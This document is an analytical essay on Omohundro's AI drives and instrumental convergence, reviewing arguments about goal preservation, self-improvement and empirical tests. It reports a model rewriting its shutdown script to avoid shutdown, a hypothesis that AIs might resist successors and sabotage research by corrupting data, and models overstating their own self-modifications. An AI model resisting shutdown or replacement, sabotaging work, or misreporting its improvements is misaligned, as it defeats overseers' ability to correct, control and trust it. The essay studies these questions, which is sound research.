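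One kind of agent knows its goal and its surroundings but doesn't always choose the best action. At the start, its choice has an expected value within some small amount ε of the best available. If it can modify itself, the expected value it loses from step t onward can be as large as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility that any agent can get, since each step is worth at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, that maximum is 100, and the possible loss after 500 steps is about 1.5. After about 920 steps the possible loss is the full 100, so an agent that began almost perfectly aligned with its original goal could by then be contributing nothing to it.

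This happens because the agent discounts the future. At γ = 0.99, a loss 920 steps away counts about one ten-thousandth as much as the same loss today. A change that ruins the agent's distant behavior can therefore look like a tiny mistake when the agent makes it. Omohundro expected caution because a bad change would be permanent, but permanence matters much less to an agent that discounts the distant future heavily.

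Tětek and colleagues found no such decay in agents that always choose the action they judge best but have slightly wrong knowledge. If such an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the possible loss is 2 out of 100, and neither the loss nor the error in the agent's goal grows with time.

Limited knowledge is safer than poor choice in that self-modification doesn't make the resulting loss worse, but that loss can still be very large. If an agent's beliefs about what will happen next can be off by one percentage point at every step, the formula gives a worst-case loss of between about 50 and 100 out of 100, whether or not the agent can modify itself.

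These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decay this way. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no one corrects it along the way. Even so, their result means we can't assume that a nearly rational system would nearly preserve its goal.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

A more recent objection applies even to agents that make no mistakes. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without violating instrumental rationality, the kind of rationality Omohundro's argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this as adopting suitable means to one's ends. On their account, the agent never fails at a goal it still has. Before it gives up the goal, it hasn't yet failed to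 achieve it, and afterward the goal is no longer one of its ends, so it has no duty to pursue it.

Southan and colleagues argue only that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

A critic on the LessWrong forum answered *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that the wall stays unpainted only after she has stopped caring about it. The critic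 says this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the necessary means to it, and that the second failure happens while she still has the goal.

The critic is right about the kind of agent Omohundro described. His chess robot's utility is the total number of games it wins in a given future, regardless of what it wants by then. If abandoning chess today lowers that total, doing so has lower expected utility, and a rational agent won't choose it. The timing doesn't matter because the robot makes the comparison before it changes.

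But the objection does show that the argument for goal preservation assumes a goal still counts after the agent loses it. A goal may count only while the agent has it, in which case it gives the agent no reason to keep it. In the forum discussion, Southan accepted that AI systems might well protect their goals for other reasons, such as people building them to value things as humans do. He pointed out that this argument covers fewer systems than Omohundro and Bostrom intended their claims to cover, which included minds very unlike any that exist.

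In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that rational choice favors preserving one's desires even when those desires are picked at random. This supports goal protection as a tendency across many possible goals. What Omohundro meant by a drive is closer to such a tendency than to a strict requirement of rationality.

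## How the case was received and how it bears on present AI systems

Philosophers now usually discuss Omohundro's drives under the name "instrumental convergence", which Nick Bostrom gave them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering but dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He noted that filing a tax return helps people achieve many aims by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain intermediate goals makes success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

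Bostrom also split self-improvement into "cognitive enhancement", which covers better reasoning, greater intelligence and more information, and "technological perfection", which covers more efficient ways of getting results, including faster algorithms. The chess robot's new search routine, Omohundro's standard example of self-improvement, therefore falls largely under technological perfection.

He expected less pressure toward rationality than Omohundro did. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker. But if it never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, it loses little by keeping those beliefs and avoids the effort of fixing them.

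Bostrom allowed several exceptions to the claim that agents will seek cognitive enhancement. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. Intelligence also takes time, memory and processing power, and may not be worth them. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Some agents may prefer not to know certain things, or may do better in dealings with others by staying ignorant. Bostrom expected many agents to value enhancement to some degree, but he claimed a very high value only for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and then shape the future as it liked.

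Omohundro thought his basic point was too simple to need much defending. In a 2016 post, he put each drive into one conditional sentence about a machine whose goal is to play good chess. If turning it off would stop it from playing chess, it should try to stay on. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get them. If changing its goal would lead to less chess, it should resist the change, and if copying itself would lead to more chess, it should make copies. His sentence about improving algorithms has the same form.

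Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, but that people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphizing, or that the logic applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. He had expected people to accept the problem and start working on safe designs.

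None of those complaints undermines the conditional claims. However, the claims leave out what self-improvement uses up, such as time. In the earlier example, a chess robot with time for only 100 games could play better if it studied, but it should just play because studying would take time away from the games.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised more careful doubts in a 2012 review of several famous predictions about AI. They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They thought the 2008 paper gave strong evidence for the weak claim, because every step it describes makes the AI better at achieving its original goal. The strong claim needs further assumptions, which they tried to identify by considering human beings as an example.

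Omohundro had cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, so Armstrong and colleagues argued that people without that desire should count as evidence against it. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, humans should show the drives too, and many don't. People seldom work at becoming more rational, some give up mental ability for pleasure, and many reject high-powered careers. The Puritan John Cotton even warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan.

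One commenter replied that trading an instrumental good for a final one is no counterexample. People who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti may still have earned the money in order to spend it. This is a good answer about people who give up some sharpness for pleasure, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. If any final good can outweigh the drive, we can't predict how often a system will act on the drive just from knowing that it has it. The answer also doesn't fit Cotton, who thought learning would put a person's abilities to work for the wrong side and wasn't trading it for something he enjoyed more.

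Armstrong and colleagues also gave four reasons why a system might not become rational in the economists' sense:

- Full rationality takes too much computation, so a real system can get only part of the benefit.
- A utility maximizer will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain inside it. A system that isn't yet a maximizer might decide that becoming one is too dangerous, because it could permanently lose values it has failed to write down.
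- Flawed preferences may do little harm in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they generally don't lose money to the same blatant trick again and again.
- Members of a group may all agree to give up some rationality for the sake of cohesion.

Bales later developed the third reason further. All four concern the step from self-improvement to rationality, and even if all four are correct, a system could still have good reason to write itself a faster search routine. Armstrong and colleagues suggested treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, as economists treat supply and demand curves. Even if the model is wrong, designers can use it to explain how and why their own system will behave differently.

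### Why a system might refuse to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib (2024) raises a modern version of Cotton's worry in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that an AI has the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. By "fear" he means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid. His argument puts two of Omohundro's drives, self-improvement and goal protection, in conflict, because only a system that protects its goals has this reason to refuse improvement.

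Salib starts from how developers train AI. Training rewards behavior that goes along with the intended goal, so the system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the goal in training. In one experiment, an AI needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

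Suppose training has rewarded an AI for making paper clips, and the AI now cares about bending metal into clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is somewhere in billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to interpret. It faces the same problem if it retrains itself.

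Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure it shares the AI's goals).

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| It recognizes the risk before it gains either of the other abilities | Waits until it can align a successor before improving itself |
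| It can improve itself, then recognizes the risk, then can align a successor | Starts improving, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| It can align a successor before it recognizes the risk | Improves itself as far as it can, without a pause |

Salib thinks AIs will become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To recognize the risk, an AI needs to understand only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Most people can follow that idea, and GPT-4 could already explain it. Few people can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AIs have any influence over it. He acknowledges that people might continue without the AIs' help, but thinks AIs might sabotage the research by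 corrupting data or adding bugs.

The economist Joshua Gans made a similar case earlier with a formal economic model. According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in accumulating power, and that the AI can't solve alignment. Salib considers both assumptions contestable and doesn't rely on them.

Salib's own argument works best for an AI that retrains its network or trains a new one. Other kinds of improvement are safer for the AI. Salib concedes that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but he adds that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. The point about the factory is weaker if the AI can rent computers. Salib considers copying riskier than faster hardware, because two AIs that each care only about the metal they themselves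 bend would be competitors, however alike they are.

Better tools look safer than any of these. A chess robot can write a new search routine or consult a database of openings without touching the part of itself that holds its goal. The robot in the earlier example should accept an improvement if the risk of losing its goal is no higher than a threshold of just under 10 percent. Salib's reasons for thinking that retraining could be riskier than that don't apply to a database of chess openings. A cautious AI would therefore put off retraining while it improved its tools, hardware and knowledge. Whether anyone would notice a plateau depends on how much more capable those improvements could make it.

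### How much instrumental convergence predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He starts by separating what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since it would take a lot of time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to make itself smarter, because that would delay the milk.

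Gallow then imagines picking an agent's desires at random, so that we have no reason to expect it to like any one possible world more than another. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those with more predictable results. The expected utility of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, some of which the agent likes and some of which it dislikes, so it tends to land near the middle. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

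√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability of world W if the agent chooses that act. An act that is certain to produce one particular world scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 1/2. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of being the agent's favorite, and also of being its least favorite. In Gallow's illustration, three acts with different spreads have a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being chosen. An agent can't easily foresee what it will do once it is smarter, so he takes this as some reason to expect less cognitive enhancement, not more.

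Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to Omohundro's case. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to extract more information from evidence the agent already has. An agent can always ignore the new information and act as it would have anyway, so an improvement that uses up no resources never takes away an option. If it adds options, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.

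Gallow's and Tarsney's results are closer than they look, because both find a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. They differ mainly in how they picture self-improvement. Gallow stresses that it makes the agent's future choices harder to predict, while Tarsney stresses that it adds options. Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change, but Salib argues that a self-improving AI often couldn't be certain of this.

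Even on Tarsney's account, the prediction often fails, because most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent, with the other three equally likely. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with any of the others should choose the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance is 50 percent instead of 33. We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

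Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents are far from absolute power. It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. One example is the hypothetical first superintelligence that Bostrom describes.

### Improvement that people assign

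AI systems already help improve AI, because people give them the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI had described how it was using AI to speed up its research. At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that this acceleration was creating new dangers, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

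People at OpenAI decided to use AI for AI research. Good's intelligence explosion would depend on this kind of work, which also makes Omohundro's first premise, that a system is able to change itself, easier to believe. But Omohundro claims that a system with some other job, such as playing chess, would start improving itself without being asked, and success at assigned work isn't evidence of that.

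If AI agents did such work well and without resistance, that would be weak evidence against Salib's prediction that an AI will hold back if it fears its successor. But today's agents may not have stable goals of their own for a successor to threaten.

### Improvement that nobody asked for

Researchers have tested AI models for self-preservation, another of Omohundro's drives. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown. This isn't evidence of a drive to self-improvement, because a model can work out that a shutdown would end its task without knowing how to improve itself.

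Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to Omohundro's question. He wrote that researchers had largely not examined what language models do when they have tools to modify themselves. He gave such tools to six models released in 2024 and 2025. The models could rewrite only their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, and not their code or training.

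Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round it could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile. The limit was normally 20 rounds. Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs.

| Instruction | Runs in which the model declared itself finished |
|---|---|
| No assigned goal | 15 of 18 |
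| Make yourself happier | 9 of 18 |
| Make yourself better | 7 of 18 |

The choice of model made more difference than the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to the 101st version, and it still hadn't declared itself finished.

The runs with no assigned goal neither support Omohundro's argument nor count against it. Most of the models soon stopped, but his argument begins with a goal that improvement would serve, and nobody had given these models one. Every model wrote itself at least one new prompt, but each had just received tools for doing so. A better test would give a model a long, unrelated job, leave its instructions or code within reach, and record whether it worked on them without any suggestion that it should.

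Omohundro's argument also requires that models can recognize an improvement, and the experiment provides better evidence on this. Stroganov took pairs of successive prompts from the runs in which models were trying to become better, and used each prompt to generate an answer to the same question. The same model, still using the older prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

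GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, although it had described its changes as significant advances. GPT-5.1's newer prompts won three comparisons and lost eight, with seven undecided. Claude Opus 4.5's newer prompts won seven of ten, mostly because its first prompt was better than none. Opus had rejected 72 percent of its own drafts, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. In the earlier chess example, a robot that installed a new search routine without checking it would win fewer games on average than one that had never studied.
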